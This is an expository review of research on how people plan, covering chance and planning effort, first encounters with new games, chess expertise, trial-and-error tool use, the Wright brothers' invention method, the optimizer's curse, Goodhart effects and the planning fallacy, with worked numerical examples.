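Planning is less useful when chance can undo it. In *Environmental stochasticity reduces human planning effort*, Lei, Olieslagers and colleagues (2026) had people move down a triangle of treasure chests, going left or right at each row. Every chest showed a number of points from 1 to 9. Three experiments, with 100 people each, introduced chance in different ways. In the first, some chests gave a random number of points instead of the number shown. In the second, the values of chests further down could change after each move. In the third, choosing left could move the player right, and vice versa.

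The researchers told people how much randomness to expect and measured how long they thought before their first move. In all three experiments, people thought for less time as randomness increased. Based on the fitted trends, thinking time was roughly 37% to 47% shorter at the highest level of randomness than with none. Sass and colleagues also found that people started sooner in asteroid fields, though their estimated planning depth fell by at most 0.05 steps. Thinking time is only an indirect measure of planning, but an idealized planner that balanced reward against effort also planned less carefully as randomness increased.

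People also seemed to simplify the problem by treating chance as certainty. The models that best described their choices looked a limited number of rows ahead and took the labels at face value. Suppose that a player's next two chests are equal, and the row below them shows 2, 9 and 8. Going left leads to a choice between the 2 and the 9, and going right leads to a choice between the 9 and the 8. Someone who ignores chance sees no difference, because she can reach the 9 either way. But if each choice has a 25% chance of going wrong, the next step is worth

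$$0.75 \times 9 + 0.25 \times 2 = 7.25$$

if she has gone left, and

$$0.75 \times 9 + 0.25 \times 8 = 8.75$$

if she has gone right. The right side is better because a slip there costs her almost nothing.

Ignoring chance is less of a mistake when only some chests pay random amounts. If half of them do, a chest labelled 9 is worth 7 on average and a chest labelled 3 is worth 4. The labels exaggerate the differences between routes but still rank them correctly. A planner who calculated correctly would therefore choose much the same routes as one who ignored chance, though with a weaker preference. People's choices did depend less on the labels as more chests paid random amounts. The two planners differ most clearly when every chest pays a random amount, because the one who calculated correctly would then be indifferent to the labels. People still tended to favour higher numbers in that case.

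Lei and colleagues expect that people may put in more effort, rather than less, when uncertainty comes from ignorance that thinking or exploring could reduce. The uncertainty in their game was different, because no amount of thought could reveal which chests would pay a random amount. A visitor to a new city may do well to study the subway map for longer because it is unfamiliar, but this won't tell her which train will break down.

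## How do people approach problems they have never met before?

Someone starting an unfamiliar board game has no cached values for its moves and no practised routines, and doesn't yet know which positions would make good subgoals. In most of the experiments described so far, people had dozens of rounds to learn which choices earned rewards. First attempts are harder to study because each person can make only one per problem, so researchers need many people or many problems.

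### Judging a game before playing it

In *People use fast and flat simulation to reason about new games*, Collins, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied how over 1,000 people reason about 121 board games, almost all of them new to the participants. In every game, two players take turns placing pieces on a grid, as in tic-tac-toe, and usually try to get a certain number in a row. In some games only diagonal lines count, in others the second player places two pieces on their first turn, and in others the first player to complete a line loses.

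Before playing any of the games, 238 people read the rules of some of them and estimated how likely the first player was to win and how likely a draw was. These two estimates give the game's expected payoff, which is 1 if the first player is sure to win, −1 if she is sure to lose, and 0 if the game favours neither side.

The researchers explain these estimates with a model called the Intuitive Gamer. Its simulated player looks only one step ahead. She gives every empty square a score,

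$$V = 2^{n_1} + 2^{n_2} + 2^{1-\xi}.$$

n₁ is the length of the longest line that a piece on the square would give her, counting only lines that could still win. It is 0 if the piece would not touch any of her other pieces. n₂ is the length the opponent would get by moving there, minus 0.5 because people tend to put attack ahead of defence. The last term favours squares near the centre, where ξ is the distance from the centre on a scale from 0 to 1. Moves that win or prevent a win count for more.

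Suppose that five in a row wins, and that two squares are equally far from the centre. A piece on one would turn her line of two into three, and a piece on the other would stop her opponent from doing the same. Leaving out the centre term, the scores are

$$V(\text{extend}) = 2^{3} + 2^{-0.5} \approx 8.7$$

$$V(\text{block}) = 2^{0} + 2^{2.5} \approx 6.7.$$

She doesn't always choose the move with the higher score. The probability that she chooses a move rises exponentially with its score, so she is about eight times as likely to extend as to block. She gives a piece that builds two lines no credit for the second, though a double threat often wins because the opponent can block only one line. She would have to look further ahead to see this advantage.

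To judge a whole game, she imagines about six matches between two players like herself and counts the results. If the first player wins three, loses one and draws two, she estimates that player's payoff as (3 − 1)/6, or about 0.33. She may follow each match to its end, but she picks every move by looking one step ahead. She therefore traces six long paths through the decision tree and looks only one move down the branches beside them.

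The table compares the Intuitive Gamer with other models. R² is the share of the game-to-game variation in people's average estimates that a model accounts for. When the researchers used half of the participants to predict the other half, R² was 0.82, so other models have almost no room to improve on the Intuitive Gamer.

| How the simulated players choose moves | R² with people's estimates |
|---|---|
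| One step ahead, with some randomness (Intuitive Gamer) | 0.81 |
| About five steps ahead | 0.65 |
| Monte Carlo tree search | 0.60 |
| One step ahead, always taking the highest score | 0.53 |
| At random | 0.47 |

Monte Carlo tree search, a method from game-playing programs, tries out many continuations and concentrates on the promising ones. Both it and the five-step model play better than the Intuitive Gamer, but they fit people worse because people misjudge the games in the way a shallow player would. The misjudgements were not severe. For 78 of the games, the researchers could estimate the result of perfect play, and people's estimates matched it with an R² of 0.62. The Intuitive Gamer evaluates about 500 times fewer positions than the five-step model.

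The figure of six imagined matches is inferred from how much people's estimates differed. The more matches each person imagines, the closer their estimates should be. The actual spread fitted five to seven matches per person, or about four if people sometimes stopped partway. People had to think about each game for at least a minute and could place pieces for both sides on an on-screen practice board, so they may have played some of the "imagined" matches there.

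Another 246 people judged how fun the games would be. Three measures from the simulated matches accounted for most of the predictable variation in their answers: how evenly matched the players were, how often the Intuitive Gamer beat a player who moved at random, and how long the matches lasted. People seem able to use a few quick simulations to decide whether a problem is worth their time before they try to solve it.

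### The first match

In the next experiment, 302 people played each other at 40 of the new games and at tic-tac-toe. Each person played a game only once, with no time limit and a 50-cent bonus for each win. The one-step model, the Intuitive Gamer, predicted their 9,892 moves better than the alternatives. It typically gave the move a person made about 1.7 times the probability that the five-step model did, and about twice the probability expected from random play. Individual moves therefore remained hard to predict, but it was the best single model of play in 37 of the 41 games and for 259 of the 302 players.

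The model predicted people's moves less well late in a match, when models that look further ahead did about as well. Fewer squares are open by then, so looking ahead takes less effort, and some players may have been more motivated near the end. The model also did less well on tic-tac-toe, which people already knew, and on the most unusual games, especially those where completing a line loses. On crowded boards, people sometimes missed a winning or blocking move that even the one-step player would have made.

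Collins and colleagues point out that their games were new only within a familiar genre. Anyone who has played tic-tac-toe knows that a longer line is usually progress, and the researchers, some of them expert players, built that knowledge into the scores. The study shows how people act when they can borrow a measure of progress from something similar, but not where they would get one for a problem that resembled nothing they knew. The poor fit for the games with reversed rules is a reason not to assume that the same method would apply to such problems.

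People aren't always limited to looking one step ahead, either. In a study by Eluchans and colleagues, people playing a game on their phones seemed to look further ahead in grids that required it, though they had dozens of grids to practise on and could see every gem from the start.

### What practice adds

Van Opheusden, Kuperwajs and colleagues (2023), in *Expertise increases planning depth in human gameplay*, studied how planning changes as people gain experience of four-in-a-row, played on a four-by-nine board with about 12 quadrillion possible positions. They fitted a model whose simulated player scores positions by the patterns on the board, searches the most promising line first, prunes poor branches, and sometimes overlooks a pattern.

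Thirty people played a game against computer opponents in five sessions. By the last session, their estimated planning depth had risen by about one move, and they overlooked fewer patterns. Their average rating rose by 90 points, enough to win about 63% of games against a previously equal opponent. The researchers attribute 36 of those points to deeper planning and 46 to better attention. The players didn't get better at judging how much each pattern was worth. Among 1,000 people who played the game on their phones for fun, planning depth rose by a similar amount over 100 games, and their judgment of what patterns were worth also improved.

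The increase in planning depth is better established than the exact depth. The model gives a typical depth of four to six moves, which is more than players report. Its simulated player often keeps searching after the decision is settled, and the estimates fall when the researchers let the search stop early. The model also allows later moves to be much vaguer than the first few. This may partly explain why people in their first session already appear to plan about five moves ahead, while Collins and colleagues' novices appear to plan one. Another reason may be that people had a whole session in which to learn, while the novices played each game only once.

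In a separate experiment, people who had 20 seconds per move looked further ahead than people who had 5, but they played no better. According to the model, they also overlooked more patterns, which cancelled the benefit of looking further ahead.

### Search and recognition in chess

Experienced players in the four-in-a-row study were also better at remembering the patterns that matter for judging a position. Van Opheusden and colleagues suggest that seeing these patterns more clearly lets a player evaluate positions faster and so search deeper in the same time. Since 1946, when the Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot asked chess players to think aloud while choosing a move, chess researchers have argued about whether pattern recognition or deep search matters more.

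De Groot found that world-class players spotted promising moves much sooner than good amateurs, though they didn't consider many more moves. Gobet, in *Forward search, pattern recognition and visualization in expert chess*, recounts de Groot's remark that Max Euwe, a world champion, understood a position better after five seconds than a strong amateur did after fifteen minutes. De Groot's stronger players also rebuilt positions from memory more accurately after a brief look. In 1973 William Chase and Herbert Simon compared players' memory for real and scrambled positions and concluded that experts store familiar groups of pieces, which they called chunks. Dennis Holding argued instead that chess skill rests on search, evaluation and general knowledge.

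Cutting chess players' thinking time should harm search more than recognition, so it is one way to separate the two. Gobet and Simon (1996), in *The Roles of Recognition Processes and Look-Ahead Search*, found that a top grandmaster's rating was only slightly lower when he played about half a dozen strong opponents at once. Christopher Chabris and Eliot Hearst later used a computer to count blunders in games between elite players. The players made 5.02 blunders per 1,000 moves with about three minutes per move, and 6.85 with less than 30 seconds.

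Chabris and Hearst considered this a substantial increase and took it as evidence for search. Gobet considers it small, given that the players had less than a sixth of the time, and takes it as evidence for recognition. But a planner who relied entirely on search might not lose much either, because the decision tree grows so fast. With 30 moves to consider at every step, searching a sixth as many positions reduces the depth by only

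$$\frac{\log 6}{\log 30} \approx 0.53$$

of a step. A player who considered only three moves at each step would lose about 1.6 steps. The blunder counts therefore can't settle the matter without a theory of how much each lost step should cost. As Gobet notes, they also leave out the small errors that decide many games at this level.

Connors, Burns and Campitelli (2011), in *Expertise in complex decision making*, repeated de Groot's procedure with 22 players. Grandmasters and international masters searched faster than weaker players, but the researchers concluded that the results still agreed with de Groot and with theories of pattern recognition. Petrova (2026), in *The cognitive difference between amateur and expert chess players*, reports on a study of 51 students with up to two years of basic training. Their memory for real positions accounted for 35% of the differences in their estimated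 ratings, while measures of planning didn't predict their ratings. However, the planning test was the Tower of Hanoi, which doesn't measure how far ahead a player looks during a game, so the result shows only that general planning ability may matter little for chess beginners.

Skill also seems to include knowing when to search. *Time Spent Thinking in Online Chess Reflects the Value of Computation* (Russek, Acosta‐Kane and colleagues, 2025) used over 12 million online games and a chess program to estimate how much a deep search would improve on a shallow one in each position. Players thought for longer where a deep search would help more, and stronger players showed this pattern more clearly.

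The dispute has narrowed because both sides now accept that experts search ahead and also recognize patterns. Gobet and Waters (2023), in *Searching for answers*, accept that van Opheusden and colleagues showed that more skilled players search deeper, though in a relatively simple game. In Gobet's account, recognition works at every step of the search by suggesting which moves to imagine next. It can lengthen a search by making each step easier, or shorten it by making the answer obvious, so search depth alone is a poor measure of how much a player recognizes. Kuperwajs and colleagues describe an intermediate proposal, in which novices become experts through better search and experts become grandmasters through better recognition. They add that no theory of chess planning yet specifies the process step by step.

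On either view, an expert's search is effective in large part because of experience with the game. A person facing a new problem lacks that experience, and may do better to try something and see what happens.

### Trying things out

In *Rapid trial-and-error learning with simulation supports flexible tool use and physical reasoning*, Allen, Smith and Tenenbaum (2019) gave 94 people a series of physical puzzles on a computer. In each one, the player had to get a red object into a green area by placing one of three oddly shaped tools in the scene. The player could then only watch as the tool fell, knocked into things or propped them up, but could reset the scene and try again if the attempt failed.

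People solved 81% of the puzzles on average, with rates ranging from 31% for the hardest to 100% for the easiest. They took an average of 4.5 attempts per puzzle. They therefore seldom planned a full solution in advance, but they needed far fewer attempts than someone placing tools at random would.

Allen and colleagues explain this with a model that repeats three steps. The simulated player first samples an action, by choosing a tool and a place for it above or below something that can move. Then she imagines the result four times, with a little randomness in how objects bounce off each other. She scores the action by how much closer it brings the red object to the goal:

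$$\text{score} = 1 - \frac{\text{average closest distance with the tool}}{\text{closest distance without it}}.$$

Suppose a ball would stop 10 centimetres short of its target if she did nothing, and in her four simulations it stops 0, 1, 3 and 4 centimetres away. The average miss is 2 centimetres, which is 80% smaller, so the action scores 0.8. If that score meets her standard, she tries the action without looking for a better one, which is called satisficing. If nothing has met the standard after about five ideas, she tries the best of them. She then uses the imagined and real results to decide where to look next, favouring tools and positions that brought the ball close to the target.

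The simulated player needed 4.2 attempts on average, and the puzzles that people found hard were mostly hard for it too. It simulates up to about twenty outcomes for each real attempt, so most of its search is still internal. If it misjudges a bounce and overrates an action, a real attempt corrects the error within seconds.

Real attempts can also reveal that a person has misunderstood the problem. In one puzzle, a participant first placed a tool as a bridge, perhaps expecting the ball to start rolling by itself. When the ball didn't move, the participant tried to launch it instead, and after several more attempts found a way to hook the tool around a ledge. The model can't fully reproduce this kind of discovery, because its simulated player learns which actions work but never revises its assumptions about how objects move.

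Trial and error is unusually attractive in these puzzles because a failed attempt takes a few seconds and does no damage. An inventor who tested a flying machine this way might die on the first attempt.

### Four years to an aeroplane

According to Bradshaw and Lienert, inventors built and tested at least 100 designs between 1799, when George Cayley first described a fixed-wing aircraft, and 1909, when practical aircraft flew at an air show in Reims. Many were expensive, and some killed their pilots. Progress was slow except for Wilbur and Orville Wright, two bicycle makers from Ohio, who developed their first aeroplane in only four years.

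The psychologist Gary Bradshaw argued in 1992 that the Wright brothers succeeded because they searched differently. Most of their rivals built a whole aircraft, tried to fly it, and then changed the design. The Wrights worked on lift, control and propulsion separately. In *Invention and Artificial Intelligence*, Bradshaw describes invention as a search through possible inventions, and says a good strategy can speed up that search. He applies the idea to the aeroplane and to a group of West Virginia high-school students who built model rockets in the late 1950s.

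A simple calculation shows how much this could save. Suppose that one idea in ten works for each of the three functions. If an inventor combines three untested ideas in every aircraft, the chance that all of them work is

$$0.1 \times 0.1 \times 0.1 = 0.001,$$

so she would build 1,000 aircraft on average before one flew. If she could test each function separately, she would need about ten tests for each, or 30 in all. Separate tests also show her which part failed, whereas a crash may leave her guessing whether to blame the wings or the controls.

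The calculation assumes that the parts hardly affect each other, which is only roughly true of an aeroplane. For example, a heavier engine needs more lift from the wings. The Flight Science & Technology Research Group's *The Wright Brothers Project* says that the brothers recognized that an aeroplane consists of subsystems with different functions, but that their skill lay in combining these efficiently.

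The brothers also arranged their tests so that most failures had minor consequences. Shlien's *The Wright Brothers as Design Engineers* describes how they studied what others had written, built kites and tethered gliders, and then tested wing shapes in their own wind tunnel, all before their first powered flight on 17 December 1903. They turned to the tunnel after their 1901 glider produced only about a third of the lift they had calculated from published figures. That autumn they compared more than a hundred small model wings and used the results to design a much better glider for 1902.

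### Letting the world judge

The wind tunnel let the Wrights compare many designs by measuring them instead of relying on their own opinions. This matters because people tend to overestimate the option that looks best, and the error grows as they compare more options. Suppose a hundred wings all produce the same lift, and an inventor's guesses of their lift have a standard deviation of 10%. The wing with the highest guess will seem about 25% better than it is. If she measures the wings instead, with a standard deviation of 1%, the best-looking one will seem only about 2.5% better than it is.

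A measurement is also harder to influence than an opinion. An inventor who is attached to a particular wing can easily imagine it flying well, but her enthusiasm won't make the model produce more lift. She can still fool herself by choosing tests that favor the wing or ignoring bad results. A wind tunnel can mislead an honest inventor too, because air flows differently around a small model than around a full-sized wing. If she picks the best of a hundred models, she may pick one that does well only at that scale. The Wrights checked their wind tunnel results further by flying the resulting glider many times before adding an engine.

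Even with testing, the brothers had to decide which wings to make, what to measure and what a failure meant. Philip Johnson-Laird, a psychologist who studies reasoning, argued in 2005 that they succeeded mainly because of the quality of this thinking. They were good at using analogies, for instance. Wilbur got the idea of controlling a glider by twisting its wings when he happened to twist a long cardboard box, and the brothers designed their propellers by treating each blade as a wing that moves in a circle.

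Bradshaw and Johnson-Laird could both be right, because dividing a problem into parts doesn't solve the parts. But Bradshaw's account suggests that a rival who copied the brothers' method but reasoned less well would have made steady progress, while Johnson-Laird's suggests that he would have got stuck. Other inventors had built wind tunnels decades earlier without producing an aeroplane, which is some evidence for Johnson-Laird. However, those inventors may have differed from the Wrights in many other ways, and nobody can rerun the four years with only one thing changed.

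### Minutes and years

Most of what psychologists know about how people plan comes from tasks that last minutes, while their knowledge of projects that last years comes mostly from case histories. A player in Allen and colleagues' experiment could give up on a puzzle after two minutes. The four-in-a-row players returned for several sessions, but they were still making a long series of short decisions. Kuperwajs and colleagues acknowledge that most planning experiments use tasks that people learn quickly and have little reason to care about, and that these tasks can't capture the complexity of the real world.

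Case histories, by contrast, cover real problems at full length, but they rarely record the ideas people briefly considered and dropped, so they can't show how many plans a person compared or how highly she rated each one. Historians also choose their cases knowing how they turned out. The Wrights' notebooks and letters attract attention because their aeroplane flew, and an inventor who divided the problem just as sensibly but failed would be much less likely to have a biographer.

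## How often are people misled by their own judgement of a plan?

A planner who picks her highest-rated plan is prone to selection error, much as historians are when they pick successful inventors after the fact. Her plan may also disappoint her because a bias affects all her ratings, or because she was looking for plans that are pleasant to believe in.

### Why the favourite disappoints

Suppose that her estimates are unbiased, which means that her errors would average zero for any plan picked in advance. Let V be her estimate of a plan and μ its true value. Call the plan she chooses c and the truly best plan b. Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, gives a short proof that she should expect disappointment:

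$$V_c - \mu_c \;\ge\; V_c - \mu_b \;\ge\; V_b - \mu_b.$$

The first step holds because no plan is truly better than b, and the second because she chose the plan with the highest estimate. The right-hand side averages zero because it is her error about one fixed plan. The left-hand side, which is how much she overestimates the plan she chose, must therefore average zero or more.

The size of the error depends on how many plans she compares and how much they differ. In Smith and Winkler's simplest example, all the plans are equally good. The best-looking of three then seems better than it is by 0.85 standard deviations of judgement error, and the best-looking of ten by 1.54. If the plans differ, the error is smaller, because the plan that looks best is more often the one that is best. But the error shrinks more slowly than Smith and Winkler first reported. For three plans spaced one standard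 deviation apart, they later corrected the overestimate from 0.22 to 0.54 (Smith and Winkler, 2007).

In most real decisions, the plans differ in value and the planner doesn't know by how much. Suppose that true values and judgement errors are independent and both follow a standard normal distribution. Each rating is the sum of the two, so ratings have a variance of 2 and a standard deviation of √2. If m_N is the average highest value among N standard normal draws, her top rating averages √2 m_N. True value and error contribute equally to the spread of the ratings, so on average half of any rating is true value and half is error. The overestimate is therefore

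$$\frac{\sqrt{2}\,m_N}{2} = \frac{m_N}{\sqrt{2}},$$

which agrees with a more general formula that Arbuzov (2026), in *Decision System Engineering*, gives for choosing among items that differ in quality. For three plans, m_N is 0.846 and she overestimates her choice by 0.60. For 1,000 plans, m_N is 3.241 and she overestimates it by 2.29. Someone who compares two to four options, as people in the studies of consideration sets typically did, would be off by 0.40 to 0.73.

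Searching more widely leaves her more disappointed but with a much better plan, because the other half of the rating is true value, which rises by the same amount. The chosen plan is really worth 0.60 above average when she compares three plans and 2.29 when she compares 1,000.

Comparing more plans helps under these assumptions even if her judgement is poor. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, a 2026 paper on AI systems that repeatedly select their own best-scoring changes, gives the general rule. If a share h² of the variance in ratings comes from true value, the real gain is h² of the chosen option's rated lead over the average, and the remaining 1 − h² is overstatement. Suppose her errors are three times as large as before, so that h² is only 0.1. The best-looking of 1,000 plans would really be 1.02 above average, although she would overestimate it by 9.2. The best-looking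 of three would be only 0.27 above average.

The benefit grows slowly. With the original errors, evaluating 1,000 plans instead of 100 adds 0.52 to the true value of her choice.

### When a wider search stops paying

Normally distributed errors are rarely very large. Heavy-tailed distributions produce extreme values much more often, which can change the result completely. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) studied how the average true value of options rated above a threshold changes as the threshold rises. They assumed that errors are independent of true values and that true values have no upper limit. If very large errors are rare enough, the average grows without bound. But if errors have sufficiently heavier tails than true values, it eventually falls back to the average of all options.

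A small change to the earlier example has much the same effect. Suppose the planner judges most plans as before, but its errors on one plan in a thousand have a standard deviation of 100 instead of 1.

| Plans compared | True value of her choice, ordinary errors | True value of her choice, with rare wild errors |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 10 | 1.09 | 1.08 |
| 100 | 1.77 | 1.69 |
| 1,000 | 2.29 | 1.42 |
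| 10,000 | 2.72 | 0.04 |

If she compares three plans, she will almost never meet one that she wildly misjudges. Among 10,000 she meets about ten, and at least one of them nearly always outscores all the plans that she judged sensibly. She would do best to stop after a few hundred. (This example only imitates a heavy tail. In an astronomically large search, the true value of her choice would slowly start to rise again.)

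A wide search can be worse than picking at random if the worst plans have the biggest rating errors. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, constructed a case in which the expected true value falls towards the lowest possible value as the rating rises.

The errors can also be systematic. In an example from *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026), a decision-maker uses a simple model to choose the dose of a treatment. The true benefit peaks below the maximum dose and falls to zero at the maximum, but the model predicts the most benefit at the maximum. If the true benefit peaks at 10 when the dose is 80% of the maximum, the model predicts a benefit of 9 at the maximum dose instead of zero.

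So it matters a great deal whether people's errors about plans are heavy-tailed. Kwa and colleagues found that scores from two reward models, which are AI systems that score text, looked mostly light-tailed. A comparable test of people would need ratings and outcomes for thousands of plans, but the spring-break study had one trip per student.

### Discounting the favourite

A planner can remove selection error by moving each rating towards the average before she compares them. If comparable plans are worth M on average, the corrected estimate is

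$$M + \lambda\,(\text{rating} - M), \qquad \lambda = \frac{\text{variance of true values}}{\text{variance of true values} + \text{variance of errors}}.$$

With normal distributions, this is the average true value of plans that get that rating. She chooses by the ratings alone, so knowing that a plan came first gives her no reason to lower her estimate further, and on average the plan she chooses is as good as she expects.

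If she is equally unsure about every plan, the correction leaves their order unchanged. She makes the same choice but expects less from it. The order can change when she knows some plans better than others. Suppose that trips are usually worth about 5, with a standard deviation of 1. She rates a familiar cabin 7, with a typical error of 0.5, and a sailing course that she knows little about 8, with a typical error of 2. The corrected estimates are

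$$\text{cabin: } 5 + 0.8 \times 2 = 6.6, \qquad \text{sailing: } 5 + 0.2 \times 3 = 5.6,$$

so she should book the cabin.

A fixed discount isn't enough when errors are occasionally very large. In the example with 10,000 plans, she should cut a rating of 3 by about half, but treat a rating of 50 as almost no evidence, because only a very large error is likely to produce it. She would then prefer the plan rated 3, and searching more widely would help again.

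The correction depends on knowing how good plans usually are and how large one's errors are. Ben-Haim asks where a decision-maker is supposed to get this information. If the planner wrongly believed that trips are worth 7 on average, she would still expect 7.2 from the sailing course. Companies that run many similar experiments can get this information more easily. *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (Mudd, 2026) reports that a correction of this general type reduced bias more than existing methods did in evaluations at Meta. *Valuing Winners* (2026) adds that the best correction depends on whether the goal is to pick the best option or to predict how well it will do.

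People don't seem to make this correction without being taught to. Feiler, Tong and Ivantsova's *Good Choice, Bad Judgment* reports four studies in which students and managers behaved as though they didn't know it was needed, and were too optimistic about the options they chose. *From Noise to Bias* describes five experiments on forecasting demand for new products. People's forecasts were unbiased when they considered products one at a time, but too high when they also selected which product to launch. These experiments are the best evidence here that selection error affects people, because a general tendency to be optimistic would have raised the forecasts for single products too. According to the Tuck School of Business' *Curb Your Enthusiasm*, it is still right to choose the most promising option, and the mistake is keeping the inflated expectation.

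### Tasks that take longer than planned

The planning fallacy is people's tendency to expect their own project to go as planned, even when they know that most similar projects have run late. Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994), in *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*, asked students when they would finish various tasks and then found out when they did.

| Task | Predicted days | Actual days | Finished by the predicted time |
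|---|---|---|---|
| Honours thesis | 33.9 | 55.5 | 29.7% |
| Academic task planned for the coming week | 5.8 | 10.7 | 37.1% |
| Other task planned for the coming week | 5.0 | 9.2 | 42.5% |
| School project planned for the next two weeks | 6.0 | 7.1 | 43.6% |
| Computer exercise set by the researchers | 5.5 | 6.8 | 29.3% |

The averages in the first four rows leave out tasks that students still hadn't finished when the researchers stopped checking, so the true delays were longer. The thesis writers also predicted when they would finish if everything went as badly as it could, and fewer than half finished by that date.

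In every group, fewer than half of the students finished by the time they had predicted, so the average delay was not due only to a few very late tasks. Such tasks could raise the average even if people's guesses were right for a typical task, because a task can run months late but can't finish months early. In that case, though, about half of the students would have finished on time. The predictions were still informative, since students who expected to take longer on their theses usually did (a correlation of 0.77).

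The researchers asked 78 students to think aloud while making these predictions. On average, 71% of their thoughts were about how they would carry out the project, 7% were about past experience, and 3% were about problems that might arise. The students mostly imagined the plan going well, as if they had pruned the branches where something goes wrong.

The computer exercise tested whether recalling past work would make students' predictions more accurate. Some students first recalled how close to the deadline they had finished similar work, but they were still too optimistic (5.3 days predicted, 6.3 actual). Others also had to describe how they could end up finishing this exercise at their usual time. Their predictions were right on average (7.0 days predicted, 7.0 actual), but the typical error was still 1.9 days, about the same as the 1.8 days among students who had received no such instructions.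 They had become more cautious in general but no better at predicting which of them would be late. They remembered usually finishing about a day before the deadline, so they would have been too pessimistic if they had relied entirely on their memories.

*Backward planning* notes that later researchers have found similar underestimates in many kinds of personal, academic and work tasks. The evidence for some proposed remedies is weaker. Sanna and Schwarz reported in 2004 that students predicted more accurately after listing reasons why they might do badly in an exam. Munnich, Ortega and colleagues (2018) could not replicate this finding in *Reducing the Overconfidence Effect and Planning Fallacy*. Their result, presented on a conference poster, counts against the remedy but not against the planning fallacy itself.

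### How much of the delay is selection?

Selection error could explain some of these delays. Buehler and colleagues asked students to name tasks they intended to finish within the week. A student who thinks an essay will take two days is more likely to name it than one who thinks it will take ten, so the list favours tasks whose length students have underestimated. Records of large projects could have the same problem. If a company approves only the proposals with low cost estimates, the approved projects will run over budget on average, even if its estimates across all the proposals were unbiased.

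The computer exercise avoids most of this problem, because the researchers set the same task for everyone. Students were still late by an average of 1.3 days, so selection among tasks can't be the whole explanation. But students chose when to do the exercise, so someone who imagined several schedules and reported the most attractive one could still have made a selection error.

The results support a real bias in judgement, with selection error adding an unknown amount in some cases. Subtracting the 1.3-day gap for the assigned exercise from the 4.9-day gap for self-chosen academic tasks is not a reliable way to estimate that amount, because students in the think-aloud study also picked their own projects and were late by only 1.1 days. Differences in deadlines and tasks could easily account for gaps of this size.

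Other students predicted when the people doing the computer exercise would finish, using information about each person's plans, past completion times or both. These observers were too pessimistic, by 1.7 days on average. So the optimism has something to do with planning one's own work, rather than a general belief that such exercises are quick. Perhaps a person who is busy working out how to finish isn't looking for reasons why she might not.

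Students who finished late tended to blame causes that were temporary or specific to that task. *Rational Overoptimism (and Other Biases)* (Van den Steen, 2004) shows that people could do this even without wanting to protect a flattering opinion of themselves. In its model, rational people with different starting beliefs choose the actions they think most likely to succeed. They are then too optimistic about those actions, and attribute failures to outside causes and successes to their own choices.

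### When believing in a plan is pleasant

Motivated reasoning means reasoning towards a conclusion that one wants to reach. Wishful thinking is a closely related idea, in which wanting something to be true makes it seem more likely. Mayraz (2011) presented a model of how this could work, which takes the following form in *Priors and Desires*:

$$\ln\frac{\pi(B)}{\pi(A)} = \ln\frac{p(B)}{p(A)} + \psi\,(b-a).$$

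Here p is the probability a person would assign if she had no stake in the matter, π is the probability she actually assigns, and a and b are the payoffs if A or B happens. ψ measures how strongly her wishes influence her beliefs. Suppose a sailing lesson is equally likely to go ahead or be cancelled, and the day is worth 8 to her if the lesson goes ahead and 2 if it is cancelled. If ψ is 0.2, her wish adds 0.2 × (8 − 2) = 1.2 to the log odds, and she believes the lesson has a 77% chance of going ahead.

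This is a motivated bias in judgement. She might consider the same three trips as anyone else and misjudge them, without searching for plans that exploit the bias. The bias could still affect her choice, because it distorts her judgement most for plans with a large gap between the good and bad outcomes. The formula is a theory about beliefs and doesn't establish how large ψ is, or whether it is positive for most people. A negative value would describe someone who expects the worst.

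*An Economic Model of the Planning Fallacy* comes closer to describing people who pursue a pleasing evaluation. It proposes that people are optimistic because they enjoy expecting a task to be easy, and this enjoyment outweighs the average harm from planning badly. The theory predicts that people should become more realistic when mistakes have worse consequences. This fits earlier experiments, in which paying people for accurate predictions reduced the planning fallacy, while paying them to finish quickly made it worse.

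The payments for accuracy suggest that people can predict better than they usually do, but they don't show why people usually don't. Paying for accuracy would improve the predictions of both someone who enjoys an optimistic forecast and someone who hasn't thought hard about it. The payments for speed are better evidence about the cause, because they give people a reason to want an early finish without teaching them anything about the task. Even so, they may have led people to make more ambitious plans that they sincerely expected to follow. In Buehler and colleagues' study of self-chosen tasks, telling students that the researchers would check their accuracy had no effect on the bias, though no money was at stake.

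People can also enjoy imagining success without believing it is likely. In *Positive fantasies about idealized futures sap energy*, Kappes and Oettingen (2011) had some people imagine a desired future in idealized terms. These people had less energy afterwards than people whose fantasies questioned the desired future (in the first experiment), were negative (in the second) or were neutral (in the third). In the fourth, energy fell further when the fantasy concerned a more pressing need.

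The researchers measured energy through physical and behavioural signs. The physical sign of low energy was a weaker response of the heart and blood vessels (Sevincer and Oettingen, 2014). Low energy doesn't show that someone will fail to get a job or finish an essay, but earlier research had found that people who spontaneously have more positive fantasies tend to achieve less. In *From Feeling Good to Doing Good*, Oettingen and Gollwitzer (2019) conclude that such fantasies help people feel accomplished and happy but reduce their effort and success.

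A person who gets some of the satisfaction of success from imagining it has a reason to keep imagining, so these findings show how pursuing a pleasant evaluation could be both tempting and harmful. They don't show that people do pursue pleasant evaluations, because the experimenters decided who would fantasize. They also concern how hard people work towards a goal, not which plan they choose. According to the British Psychological Society, Kappes and Oettingen recommend fantasies that include obstacles and setbacks. That advice would make little sense if people wanted only the pleasant feeling.

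### Experiments that separate the causes

Comparing one prediction with one outcome can't separate these causes. Researchers have to change how people get their plans, or observe how people use information about their own errors. The table shows the result each cause would produce by itself.

| What the researcher does | Selection error | General bias in judgement | Pursuit of a pleasing evaluation |
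|---|---|---|---|
| Gets ratings and outcomes for rejected plans too | Only the chosen plans are overrated on average | All plans are overrated | The plans people sought out are overrated |
| Assigns a plan at random | The overestimate disappears | It remains | It disappears, unless people can talk themselves into liking the plan |
| Offers more plans to choose from | It grows by a predictable amount | It stays the same | It grows if the new plans are easier to overrate |
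| Points out a flaw in people's judgement | They correct for it if they can | They correct for it if they can | They use it |

*From Noise to Bias* compares forecasts for single products with forecasts for selected ones, and Buehler and colleagues' computer exercise comes close to random assignment. The timing of a rating can also help distinguish selection error from motivated reasoning. Some theories of motivated reasoning say that people inflate their opinion of an option after choosing it, to feel better about the choice. *Good Choice, Bad Judgment* points out that selection error should already be present in the ratings people give before they choose.

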